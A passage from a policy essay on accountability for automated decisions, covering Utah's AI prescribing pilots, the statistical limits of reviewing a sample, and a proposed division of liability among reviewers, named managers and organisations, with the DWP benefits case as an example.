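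For medical AI, Utah does part of what Green recommends. Companies that want an exemption from the state's licensing rules have to submit a safety plan, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that independent clinicians assess the evidence and the safeguards. A working group from the state's medical board also takes part. Utah has no public vote on each system, and most of the proof that human review works comes after launch.

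### From every prescription to a sample

On 5 October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how the doctors' role shrinks:

| Patients | What doctors check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
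| The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Four weeks |
| Up to the 500th | A doctor reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| After that | A doctor reviews a 10% sample, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician | Until the pilot ends |

Nolla says it will draw the final sample monthly, but the approved plan calls for a weekly one. To reach each new stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written permission. It also sends the state a monthly report. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before launch.

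These targets are sensible but statistically weak. If the doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. If none of the first 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as one in 170. A risk that high would be surprising for acne creams anyway, so the state would learn little from a pass on this second test.

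The final stage has a similar problem if few patients enrol, because the 10% sample may contain too few prescriptions to reveal a rise in errors. If the error rate rose from 2% to 4%, the sample would contain about 20 more errors at 10,000 prescriptions a month, which would be obvious, but only about two more at 1,000, which could easily be chance. A small pilot should therefore check a larger share of its prescriptions.

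In Utah's earlier pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that doctors check the first 250 renewals for each class of drug, and then about 10% at random. Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That would not meet the acne pilot's target of 95%. However, when the first doctor wanted more information before approving a renewal, a second doctor usually thought this unnecessary. The figure was 97% when counting cases in which either doctor approved, so whether a system meets such a target can depend on which doctor the company asks.

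In the other 28% of cases the system sent the patient to a doctor instead of renewing the prescription, and the doctors considered 31% of these referrals too cautious. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Reviews of single cases had revealed a pattern to someone with the power to change the setting. But the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in approving more renewals. The state has started an independent review.

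Doctors who did not work on the project were much less comfortable with it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state defended its vetting the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), and later set up the working group with the board. The state has continued to approve pilots, and *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new ones that could eventually provide care without human review.

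The acne pilot also makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system, under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm, and patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under any law that the agreement does not waive. From the 101st patient on, no doctor approves the prescription in advance, so the company can't defend itself by pointing to a doctor's approval.

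### Objections

Managers may be too far from the harm, and too well protected, for liability to affect them. British rules limit this protection by forbidding a financial firm to pay a manager's fine and forbidding insurance against it, although insurance can cover his legal costs. Distance is harder to deal with, because a manager who never meets a refused claimant might think of her as part of an error rate. But he can see that rate, which the caseworker can't, and it is what he has to make a decision about. Written warnings also make it hard for him to claim he didn't know.

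If the people who choose and monitor the settings are personally liable, good candidates might refuse the job. American companies had a similar worry after 1985, when Delaware's highest court held the directors of Trans Union personally liable for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting. Directors' insurance was already becoming expensive, and the next year Delaware let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, which most large companies did. A law that makes managers pay for every bad outcome would probably meet the same resistance. A narrower duty to run specified tests, read the results and answer warnings is easier to accept, because managers can be sure of meeting it and have less to fear from errors that nobody could have foreseen.

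Reviewing only a sample of decisions lets individual harms through. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 20 are wrong. A careful doctor who reviews a random 100 will find about two of the errors, leaving the other 18 people with a wrong decision. Whether this is worse than reviewing everything depends on how good the full review was. A hurried reviewer who looks at all 1,000 and catches a tenth of the errors also stops only two. If she would have caught three-quarters, sampling leaves another 13 people with a wrong decision. An organisation should therefore measure how many errors its full review catches, for instance with planted test cases, before switching to a sample.

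The kind of harm matters too. A patient who gets an unsuitable acne cream can stop using it, and Utah's doctors review every side effect. A family that wrongly loses its income may not be able to recover if reviewers don't find the mistake until the monthly sample. It makes sense to keep checking every case where a wrong decision would be serious and hard to reverse, and to sample the rest so that reviewers have more time for the files that need it.

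Finally, an injured person needs someone to answer for her case, and any fine a manager pays goes to the government rather than to her. This is a good reason to keep the organisation liable for damages, whatever happens to the manager. She may also want an explanation from a person who has read her file. A right to request a fresh human review, such as the one in Colorado's new law, can give her that without requiring a reviewer to look at every file in advance.

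### Who could answer for what

These measures can be combined. The reviewer would answer for checking honestly and for reporting what looks wrong. A named manager would answer for the settings, and the organisation would pay for the harm. Some parts of this arrangement have more evidence behind them than others:

| Part of the arrangement | Who answers | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting questions about a random selection of her decisions | Reviewer | Partly: accountable students made fewer errors with automated aids, but pilots did not improve |
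| Protection for honest reports of errors | Reviewer, only if she conceals an error or acts deliberately | Tested in aviation for the number of reports, not for accidents |
| Random samples that include cases the system did not flag | Named manager | The statistics are well understood; few organisations have published results |
| Fines for ignoring warnings or ending tests | Named manager | A few cases, and surveys of regulated firms |
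| Compensation for wrong decisions | Organisation, and sometimes the provider | Common, but some firms leave the fault in place |
| All of these together | Everyone above | Untested |

At DWP, a caseworker would record which documents she read and why she refused an advance. She could be disciplined for inventing a reason, but not for an honest mistake that she reported. An on-screen form would let her report that a referral made no sense. Every month, an analyst from outside the team would count these reports by age group and check a random sample of approved and unflagged requests. If older claimants kept appearing in the reports, a named official would have 30 days to change the threshold or explain in writing why not.

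The official's explanation would matter, since he might have a good reason. DWP found that its model referred older claimants too often and kept using it while retraining it. That decision may have been right if the alternative was more fraud or longer delays for everyone. Under this arrangement, the official would have to sign it and state when it expires. An auditor could then ask whether he had looked at the evidence, much as a supervisor asks the caseworker whether she opened the bank statements.

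The two duties might conflict. A caseworker who can report a bad threshold might blame it for mistakes she could have caught, or a manager might treat a lack of reports as proof that nothing is wrong. An employer could test this by introducing the arrangement in a randomly chosen half of its offices and planting the same errors in every office. It would also need to plant a fault in a setting, such as a rule that wrongly refers one group of invented claimants, and record how long each office takes to report it.
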